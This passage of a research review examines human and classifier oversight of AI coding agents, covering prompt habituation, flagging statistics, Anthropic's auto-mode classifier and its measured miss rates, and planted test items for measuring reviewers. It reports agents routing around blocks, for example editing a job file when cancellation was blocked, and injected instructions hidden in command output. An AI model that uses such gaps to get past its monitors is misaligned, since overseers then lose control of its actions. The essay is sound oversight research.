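The threefold fall in 2014 includes the people who answered pop-ups for 150 seconds, so it implies that only about 16% of them responded. Busse and colleagues say that for retyping, the share who responded in 2014 rose with the number of pop-ups, but that retyping remained slow and annoyed many people.

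In 2019, swiping no longer prevented the decline. The share who responded fell by a third between the first pop-up and the twentieth, and a fall that large would happen by chance less than one time in 50. Busse and colleagues suggest that the pool of online workers may have changed in the five years between the experiments. Swiping still more than doubled the share of people who noticed the message after 20 pop-ups, though it added nearly three seconds to each one. The finding that swiping helps people notice messages therefore seems fairly secure, but it may not prevent habituation.

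Because none of these people stood to lose anything, Busse and colleagues ran a larger experiment with money at stake and analysed data from 1,236 people. Each pop-up asked whether to show a message and named its signer. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they accepted from the University of Bonn, up to 50 cents, but lost all their earnings if they accepted one from an unknown signer. Others did the same task without a bonus.

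The bonus cut the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. With plain pop-ups, the rate was 16 points higher for people who began with 20 safe messages than for people who began with one. Swiping removed nearly all of that increase.

Some of the 16-point increase may be a prevalence effect rather than a result of repetition, because unknown signers were also rarer in the longer runs. They appeared in roughly one message in 20, compared with about half of the messages for people who had begun with only one. Swiping may help against that effect too. However, the participants had no other work to do, and their instructions told them exactly which signer to accept, a simple rule that developers rarely have.

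### A drug alert that was hard to get past

Hospitals have tried a much stronger demand on the reviewer. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial, first reported in 2010, of an alert about warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic that can cause bleeding when taken with it. When a doctor ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the alert blocked the order. The doctor usually had to phone the pharmacy to get past it. Doctors could override it on screen only by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, and they did this for just seven alerts.

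The trial randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, either to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk. The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Near-blocking alert | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered an alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
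| Not reordered within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

The ethics board that oversaw the trial had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half of the clinicians. The board later stopped the trial early because the alert had interfered with the treatment of four patients. Two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. A third waited three days for the antibiotic, and the fourth, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic they needed to prevent an infection. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, says none of the four came to harm.

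The alert disrupted the care of four of the 52 patients it concerned, or about one in 13. Nobody knows whether it prevented more harm than it risked. Strom and Schinnar note that finding out would have required checking what happened to the patients who went on to receive both drugs.

The near-block made these clinicians reorder far less often, but the trial did not measure whether they had become better at recognising which patients needed both drugs. The effect weakened after the first three months, though the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have learned to get round the alert or stopped taking it seriously.

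Most refusals of a safe command do a developer far less harm than a three-day delay in treatment does a patient. But an agent might be restoring a service that customers depend on, and a near-block would then need a quick override for someone with a good reason. In the hospitals, the pharmacist provided the override and was someone knowledgeable the doctor could talk to, but a developer working alone at night has nobody in that role.

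### Reading a prompt that doesn't show the danger

Reading the crucial words doesn't ensure that a person will act on them. In the plug-in experiment, 31 of the 96 people who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft" did so and then installed the software. Later, 23 of those 31 could pick the fake name from a list, so they had seen it before installing.

In pilot tests, people who had done this often explained that they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore tried a dialog that required no action but included an extra sentence saying that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognise. Installations from the fake publisher fell from 61% to 43%, while installations from Microsoft stayed at about 64%. The improvement in people's ability to tell the two apart fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, adding one relevant fact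 raised d' about as much as making people swipe.

Permission prompts often omit the relevant fact. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a hypothetical agent that runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, on a project that relies on a malicious package. During compilation, the package reads the key that the developer uses to log in to other machines and alters the developer's settings. The prompt shows only `cargo build`, so making the reviewer retype the command would not reveal the danger.

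Other prompts show a long command for a simple action. In an example from the same paper, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, a command for editing files directly. A reviewer who wants to approve only the replacement has to work out what the script does, and could easily agree to many later edits by picking the wrong option.

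One remedy is to show the reviewer what a command has done before the change becomes final. A file system built for this purpose lets the agent run commands but holds back its changes until the user accepts them. Before accepting, the user sees a list of files that the agent has changed, deleted or renamed. A line showing that the agent has added a stranger's key to the list of people allowed to log in is much harder to misread than the script that added it.

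This approach doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, making a payment or leaking a password. To prevent leaks, the system still asks before an agent opens a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file.

In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see what their commands had changed noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user to review. Agents also completed 112 routine tasks as reliably as before, with fewer interruptions. These results show that the system keeps harmful changes reversible, but not how well people spot those changes during review. A reviewer given a list of 300 changed files at the end of a session may skim it just as they would have skimmed approval prompts.

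### Stating the consequence

Hossain and colleagues come closest to testing whether better information improves approval decisions about AI agents. Their November 2026 experiment had 20 volunteers for each of four screens, and it also measured how well people understood the action and how long they took. The last two screens in the table contained the same facts, but one arranged them as a log and the other around the consequence of the action.

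The values of d' and c in the table are calculated from the pooled decisions, with a rejected unsafe action as a hit.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Comprehension questions right | Median seconds | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
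| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

With each step down the table, volunteers understood the action better and told safe actions from unsafe ones more accurately. They also became somewhat more willing to refuse, and rejected a few more safe actions. The ten-second delay in the game experiment had also increased refusals, but without helping participants judge more accurately what to refuse.

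Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. There is only weak evidence that arranging the facts around the consequence helps further, because the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues also did not preregister the analysis, which they describe as exploratory.

The benefit also seems to depend on the kind of danger. In tasks with 12 steps, volunteers approved 13 of 60 unsafe actions when the screen stated the consequence and 20 of 60 when it showed the log. But when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

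Volunteers spent twice as long on the stated consequence as on the short description, and rated the work as considerably more demanding. They had nothing else to do, and half of the actions were unsafe, so they had constant reason to read carefully. A developer who saw such a screen after 200 safe commands might go straight to the buttons. Nobody appears to have tested making reviewers swipe over or retype the stated consequence before approving. Retyping "shared server" would at least direct a developer's attention to the words that distinguish a harmless cleanup from the loss of a colleague's work.

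The software also has to state the consequence correctly. In the volunteers' experiment, every statement was correct. When Hossain and colleagues separately tested the program that works out consequences, it caught 107 of 120 violations of the user's instructions, missed 7 and gave an inconclusive result for the other 6. It also raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. In attacks designed to evade the program, it caught only 60 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps.

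A reviewer who has learned to rely on the statement may not look beyond it when it leaves something out. People become complacent in the same way with other reliable systems, and a clearer screen could make this worse. Hossain and colleagues link each statement to the recorded events behind it so that the reviewer can check it. They also call for an experiment that shows people wrong or incomplete statements and counts how many they catch.

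## Choosing which items to flag

A red border or a swipe can help only on the prompts that get one, so the interface needs a flagger to mark items that may be high-risk. The flagger might be a list of forbidden commands or a second AI model that reads each request. Whatever its form, it can make the same two kinds of mistake as a human reviewer.

### How many flags are correct

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a flagger marks 18 (90%) of the harmful ones. If it also marks 1% of the 9,980 harmless actions, it adds about 100 false flags, so only 18 of 118 flags, or 15%, are correct. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, there would be about 10 false flags, and 64% of the flags would be correct.

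For a prevalence p and a flagger with hit rate H and false alarm rate F,

share of flags that are correct = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

When harmful actions are this rare, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on F, the fraction of harmless actions flagged, than on H, the fraction of harmful actions caught. Catching all 20 harmful actions while still flagging 1% of the harmless ones would raise that share only from 15% to 17%.

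A designer can't turn the first flagger into the second just by making it stricter. The first has a d' of about 3.6, so with a criterion strict enough to mark only 0.1% of harmless actions, it would catch about 70% of the harmful ones. It would produce 14 correct flags and 10 false ones, and miss six harmful actions instead of two. Catching 90% at that false-flag rate requires a better flagger, with a d' of about 4.4.

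The reviewer also has to act on the flags. If the reviewer rejects 60% of the flagged harmful actions and 5% of the unflagged ones, the two together catch

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.545

or 54.5%. Of the nine or so harmful actions that get through, about seven had a flag on them. A perfect flagger would raise the total only to 60%, whereas a reviewer who rejected 80% of flagged harmful actions would raise it to 72.5%. The 60% is only an illustration, but the 5% is close to the share that Anthropic's testers stopped among the commands its classifier let through.

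The reviewer's response may depend on how accurate the flags are. A looser flagger that caught 99% of harmful actions would make the whole system worse if its extra false flags lowered the reviewer's response from 60% to below 55%.

### False flags and missing flags

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond less to later ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. A reviewer who did this would reject 15% of flagged harmful actions in the first example and 64% in the second, so the whole system would catch 14% of all harmful actions in the first and 58% in the second.

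The effect seems weaker, though, when people have other information, and a reviewer can often check a flag by reading the command. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 collision alerts from American air traffic control, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers ignored more of the true ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. A developer who is busy in another window won't have started dealing with the problem before the flag appears, so the result may not apply.

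A low response to flags can also be right, as it may have been for the "very severe" drug alerts that doctors usually overrode.

Flagging some items can also make reviewers more likely to miss problems in the rest. In 2012 Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had people search noisy images while software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed people where to look, they found more targets overall, but they looked at less of each image and missed more of the unmarked targets than they did without the software. In a second experiment the marks gave information about what an item was. People no longer missed more of the unmarked targets, but they no longer found more targets overall either. A flag on a single prompt is more like the second kind of mark, so the first result may overstate the danger for permission prompts.

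Reviewers can reasonably relax to some degree on unflagged actions. In the example, only about one in 5,000 unflagged actions is harmful, compared with one in 500 of all actions. However, the unflagged actions include every harmful action that the flagger missed.

### Flags with several levels

Flags can be graded to show how likely a problem is. *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, tested alarms that did this through colour or a synthetic voice. Participants did a tracking task and also judged from four numbers whether a signal was present. The researchers concluded that graded alarms could help people divide their attention and didn't necessarily add to their load.

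Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) later compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms while people did two tasks at once. People trusted the graded system more, followed its alarms more often and did better on both tasks. Letting people check alarms against the underlying data helped with either system, but with yes-or-no alarms the checking hurt their performance on the other task.

To see where the gain comes from, suppose the same flagger, with a d' of 3.6, marks actions red if they pass the strict threshold and yellow if they pass only the loose one.

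| Mark | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| Yellow | 4 | 90 | 4% |
| None | 2 | 9,880 | 0.02% |

A reviewer with time to read 24 items closely would reach 14 harmful actions by reading the red ones. If all 118 flags looked the same, a reviewer who chose 24 at random would reach about four. The drawback of using colors is that reviewers may learn to ignore the yellow items, which include four harmful actions and 90 harmless ones.

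### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan's attention budget in *Oversight Has a Capacity* follows a simple formula. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

where ℓ is the number of prompts so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for 25 prompts. Each prompt after that lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th prompt and stays there.

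Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A flagger gave each action a risk score, and the reviewer saw only actions that scored above a threshold.

| Capacity | Best share to show the reviewer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
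| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The number of dangerous actions missed follows a U-shaped curve as the share of actions shown to the reviewer rises. When the share is low, the flagger lets dangerous actions through without asking, and when it is high, the reviewer gets so many prompts that they approve dangerous ones. While the reviewer's attention is declining, each unnecessary prompt lowers their chance of catching any later dangerous action by two percentage points. If ten more dangerous actions reach the reviewer during that period, one unnecessary prompt leads to an average of 0.2 more misses.

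Two-thirds of Turan's test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The same formula gives a starker result for the example of 10,000 actions, with a capacity of 25 and the harmful actions evenly spread.

| What the reviewer sees | Prompts | Harmful actions shown | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flags only | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| Red and yellow flags | 118 | 18 | 9 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 20 | 4 |

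The U-shaped curve follows from a decline that Turan assumed, without human data for the capacity, the slope or the 20% floor, so these results aren't evidence about people. If the reviewer's chance of catching danger stayed constant, showing more actions would never let more danger through, and the curve would not rise on the right. Real reviewers also don't start out perfect (Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on), and they may recover during a break, which the formula doesn't allow for.

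Turan also found that reviewers may not agree on which actions to flag. Three AI models, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval and blocked. Their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. People might agree more or less than the models did, but a flagger tuned to one developer's idea of risk could easily annoy another.

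### The classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode is the largest well-documented example in deployment. It allows file reads and most edits inside the project folder without review. A separate AI model, acting as a two-stage classifier, reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes the output because attackers can hide instructions there. But this also means that if the agent looks up a list of jobs and cancels one, the classifier can't check whose job it was.

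By default it blocks actions such as deploying to production, mass-deleting cloud storage and sending out sensitive data. The user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the specific danger. According to Anthropic's documentation, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) isn't enough without naming the branch.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way, normally without a prompt to the user. A false flag therefore usually leads to a retry and doesn't use up the user's attention. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. At a false-flag rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so careful users may rarely see a prompt.

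The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff. If 20 in 10,000 actions are harmful, that rate and the classifier's 17% miss rate on real cases imply about 17 correct blocks and 40 false ones. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly cover overwriting its history.

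Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Part of the test set stayed hidden from Anthropic, so the gain is less likely to have come from tuning the classifier to the test.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks hidden in the material an agent reads, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with all the prompts and the classifier switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wants more outside confirmation before believing the problem is solved.

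The default changed for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026 (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would switch the following week on individual and team plans. By late November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

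### Independent tests of the classifier

The first outside evaluation found far higher miss rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that were clear in purpose but often vague about their target, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each request came with a fixed list of what the user had authorised, along with similar items that the agent had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

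| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the safe ones, so it couldn't tell them apart (d' was about zero). The false-block rate may be inflated, because when the classifier blocked a command that restarted several services, the agent often retried the restarts one at a time.

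Another 93 actions skipped the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project, and 51 of them were unsafe. For example, when the usual command for cancelling jobs was missing, the agent edited the file that listed the jobs. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can inspect and reverse them later, but that does little to help when a file controls something outside the project.

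Ji and colleagues say their rates aren't comparable with the 17% because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested one agent model on invented tasks in April, before Anthropic's summer changes. Still, people do give vague instructions, and the branch deletion in Anthropic's incident log began with one.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, studied a different weakness, harm that the text of a command doesn't reveal. In 102 tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. However, the researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so these results are better evidence about its design than about the version Anthropic's customers use.

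The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, with no network connection, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and approving model.

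Each dangerous task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approving model that read only the conversation blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the report of effects, Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins and 84.3% of the harmful commands, a d' of about 3.3. The report made it easier to tell harmful commands from safe ones, which a stricter criterion can't do. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt, and a malicious tool could run harmlessly in the trial and do its damage later.

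### Should routine prompts disappear?

If an interface stops asking about unflagged actions, it loses whatever the reviewer would have caught among them:

loss = flagger's miss rate × reviewer's hit rate on unflagged harmful items

With a miss rate of 10% and a hit rate of 5%, the loss is half a percentage point, or one harmful action per 100,000 actions at the example's prevalence. Fewer prompts would make up that loss if they raised the reviewer's response to flagged actions from 60% to 60.6%. With the 70% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found and the 60% hit rate of Yan's attentive volunteers, the loss would be 42 points. The 70% and 60% figures come from unrelated tasks, but they show why people can reach opposite conclusions about the same prompts.

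One reason to remove routine prompts is that harmful actions then make up a larger share of what reviewers see. In the example, one action in 500 is harmful when reviewers see every action, compared with at least one in seven when they see only the flagged ones. The prevalence effect should therefore weaken, and because prompts appear less often, reviewers should take longer to start ignoring them. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving one group of reviewers only the flags and another group the same flags among routine prompts.

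Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Without a classifier, those users would often have no check at all.

The best opposing argument is that only users know what they meant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* makes this argument at length, pointing out that requests are often imprecise and that no model, however capable, can supply a preference the user never expressed. A model acting as judge is also vulnerable to some of the attacks it is meant to stop.

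The paper reports that 15 of the 21 commercial agents it examined in April 2026 asked for approval at runtime, and that none relied on a model alone to decide what was safe. Auto mode, now a default, is hard to reconcile with the claim about relying on a model alone, although it still prompts the user after repeated blocks. The number of agents that ask for approval is weak support in any case, because the same paper describes users of these prompts as "OK-button machines".

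The argument about intent is sound, but it supports asking users what they meant more than asking them to approve every command. The user can answer "Which of these three jobs is yours?", but the classifier can't. Auto mode slightly discourages such questions, since it encourages the agent to carry on without clarification. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation when the stakes are high, instead of refusing outright.

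Some of Anthropic's customers combine automatic approval with human review. In a promotional article, *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Yet an engineer at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto relies on the classifier for other work but turns it off for production systems and checks each action by hand.

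## Planted test items as a remedy and a measurement

An engineer who checks every production command by hand may go months without seeing a dangerous one. During that time, neither the engineer nor the employer can tell whether the checking works. Planted test items can show this. They may also keep the engineer alert by making dangerous-looking commands more frequent.

With a coding agent, a test could work like this:

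1. The software picks a permission prompt at random and holds back the agent's real command.
2. It shows the text of a dangerous command instead. The text has no connection to the part of the software that runs commands, so approving it does nothing.
3. The reviewer approves or rejects it, and the software records the decision and how many prompts came before it.
4. The software tells the reviewer that this was a test and whether they caught it.
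5. It then shows the real command, which still needs an answer.

Suppose 5 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous and the software adds 20 tests. The employer can then estimate a hit rate from 20 known cases, and the reviewer sees dangerous-looking commands five times as often. Anthropic's experiment used a swap of this kind once per session, purely as a measurement.

### Fictional threats at airports

The fictional threats in airport baggage screening are also planted test items. Software called threat image projection inserts them, and a screener who reports one then sees a message that it was fictional. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* describes the software as both a test and a way to keep officers "focused and attentive".

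It is less certain that fictional threats help screeners find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said the system made the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

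The tests can also look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from a European airport. The screeners rated 34% as unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

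Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fictional threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this figure probably overstates the share of real threats they would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who score higher also do better on a certification test. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

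A user fixing a spelling mistake could easily recognize a planted command to delete a database as a test. A convincing test would fit the task and use the project's own branch and server names.

### Bursts of frequent targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues concentrated the known targets in short bursts. After some practice, people searched 1,000 simulated X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a threat. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this series. In each burst, half of the images contained a threat, and people got feedback.

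People missed no larger a share of threats between bursts than during them, so the usual rise in misses when threats are rare had disappeared. But they also raised more false alarms, and their d' stayed about the same, so the bursts had made them more willing to report a threat without making them better at recognising one.

Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen images. The 2007 bursts came about once every 100 images, and each person saw only about 20 threats between bursts, so a gradual decline after each burst would have been hard to detect.

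Wolfe and colleagues later gave newly trained airport screeners a single burst of this kind, a set of bags with frequent threats. The improvement carried over to the next set, when threats were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Practice may have contributed too. Chen and Howe report that d' rose in this study and in a cervical cancer screening study, so bursts may sometimes improve recognition too.

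The 2007 bursts added 400 images to every 1,000. At that rate, a developer who gets 200 prompts a day would get 80 more, 40 of them fake dangers.

### Scattering the tests

Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained a T. Another 50 test screens, with feedback, came either in a burst halfway through or scattered at random points. Both arrangements improved detection of the rare Ts by about the same amount. In practice, scattered tests have the advantage of never taking the reviewer off the job for long.

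The benefit depended on which targets the tests contained. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often in the tests, which may explain the difference.

If planted commands always delete files, reviewers may get no better at noticing a command that sends a password to an outside server. This risk may be smaller for short commands, which leave little to search. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied tests might also help people notice a whole category of danger, but they did not test this. In the 2007 research, frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a frequent water bottle did not help them find a rare gun.

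Becker and colleagues suggest that the tests improved sensitivity, because hits rose and false alarms didn't. But false alarms were so rare that a change in criterion would barely have shown in their rate. Chen and Howe used a harder task, in which people looked for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. Planted targets raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity (d') did not improve. The experiment was small and compared planted targets with a system of two readers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of planting targets.

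Chen and Howe told people that they had added fake targets and why, and people still became more willing to report a target. This suggests that the method can work without deception.

### Feedback and the number of tests needed

In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, planted targets improved detection whether or not people were told how they did, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from seeing targets more often. But without feedback, people missed about 30% of the planted targets, and a target they don't notice can't change what they expect. Telling reviewers about the tests they miss should therefore help.

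Feedback on every item could do harm, because it keeps reminding people how rare targets are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the usual reluctance to report rare targets was stronger in experiments with feedback on every answer than in those with none. The experiments differed in other ways too, but it seems wise to tell reviewers their results on test items without also giving feedback on each safe approval.

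The formula for the best criterion gives a rough idea of how many tests a remedy would take. Adding k planted items for each real dangerous one multiplies the odds of danger by 1 + k, so the best c falls by

ln(1 + k) / d'

After several hundred prompts, the developer caught half of the dangerous commands and rejected 0.2% of the safe ones. With 200 prompts a day, one of them dangerous, the formula gives these results.

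| Tests per day | Prevalence the developer sees | Hit rate | Safe commands rejected, of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 71% | 10 |
| 21 | 10% | 86% | 35 |

These figures are based on the assumption that the developer's criterion follows the prevalence exactly. No published experiment appears to have tested planted items as a remedy with permission prompts, so the real gain could be much smaller.

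### How many tests a measurement needs

To compare two hit rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of planted items needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that is. For the fall among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, this is

7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.0475) / 0.0144 ≈ 103

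The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks.

| Change in hit rate | Planted items in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 36 |
| 17% to 5% | 103 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 |
| 87% to 86% | About 18,300 |

The last row is roughly the decline that baggage screeners showed over 20 minutes. Researchers could detect the screeners' decline only because they had hundreds of thousands of fictional threats to analyse.

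At four tests a day, one developer would need about 52 working days to complete the 206 items for the comparison between 17% and 5%. Ten developers could do it in just over five days, but they would need somewhat more items because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The result would also apply to the team as a whole rather than to any one member.

A perfect score can also mislead. If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 30 tests gives

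m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A reviewer who catches all 30 planted test items could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 test items without a miss.

Pass marks have the same weakness. Suppose an employer retrains anyone who catches fewer than 14 of 20 planted commands. About 9% of reviewers with a true hit rate of 80% would fail by bad luck, while a quarter of those with a true hit rate of 60% would pass.

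### Random positions and safe test items

If tests always come at the end of a session, a low score could reflect either the reviewer's decline or some other feature of late prompts, such as harder commands. The software should therefore randomize both where each test appears and which command it contains. Only reviewers who are still working see late tests, so early and late scores should come from the same long sessions.

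Regular spacing would cause another problem, because a reviewer who notices that tests come every 50 prompts can relax after each one. If every prompt instead has a one-in-50 chance of being a test, the reviewer can't use the last test to predict the next. The gaps will vary a lot, and about 5% of them will exceed 150 prompts.

Dangerous test items can be used to measure only the hit rate. An employer could estimate the false alarm rate from how often a reviewer rejects ordinary prompts, but some of the rejected prompts will have been dangerous. For the developer who catches half of the dangerous commands and rejects 0.2% of the safe ones, the overall rejection rate would be 0.45%, more than twice the true false alarm rate.

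Planting some safe commands avoids this. The most useful ones look alarming, such as a command that deletes temporary build files, because they show whether the reviewer understands the command or just reacts to the word "delete". Players of the scalex.dev game blocked a harmless command of this kind almost half the time.

### Cheaper signs of attention

Planted items produce results slowly, so employers may prefer measures they can collect from every prompt. In their August 2026 paper on agent oversight, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or whether reviews take no longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

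Decision time can fall because reviewers have become more skilled or because the commands have become easier. By their 200th case, mammogram readers spent a quarter less time on each one, while their ability to discriminate (d') held steady. Decision time can also stay the same when performance changes. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%, but people spent no longer on screens without a target.

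Very short approval times are more informative than long ones. People read roughly four words a second, so a developer who approves a 40-word script after one second hasn't read it. A long time is weak evidence of reading, because the developer may have been looking at another window.

Planted items can help explain a rising **approval rate**. If the reviewer still catches as many tests as before, the agent has probably improved.

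Mouse movements are hard to interpret. In Vance and colleagues' picture-sorting experiment, mouse speed increased most for a message that people accepted no more often than before.

Eye tracking can show that someone ended a search early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. But people can also look at a target without recognising it. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, students searching without planted targets had looked directly at about 44% of the targets they missed.

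A reviewer who asks for **less information** may be inattentive, or may know the project well enough to do without it.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, a developer whose employer rewards long review times can leave each prompt open and do something else.

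Employers could plant extra tests when easily measured signs suggest that a reviewer's attention has dropped, for example after a series of very fast approvals. They should leave these extra tests out of the overall hit rate, because including them would overrepresent the reviewer's least attentive moments.

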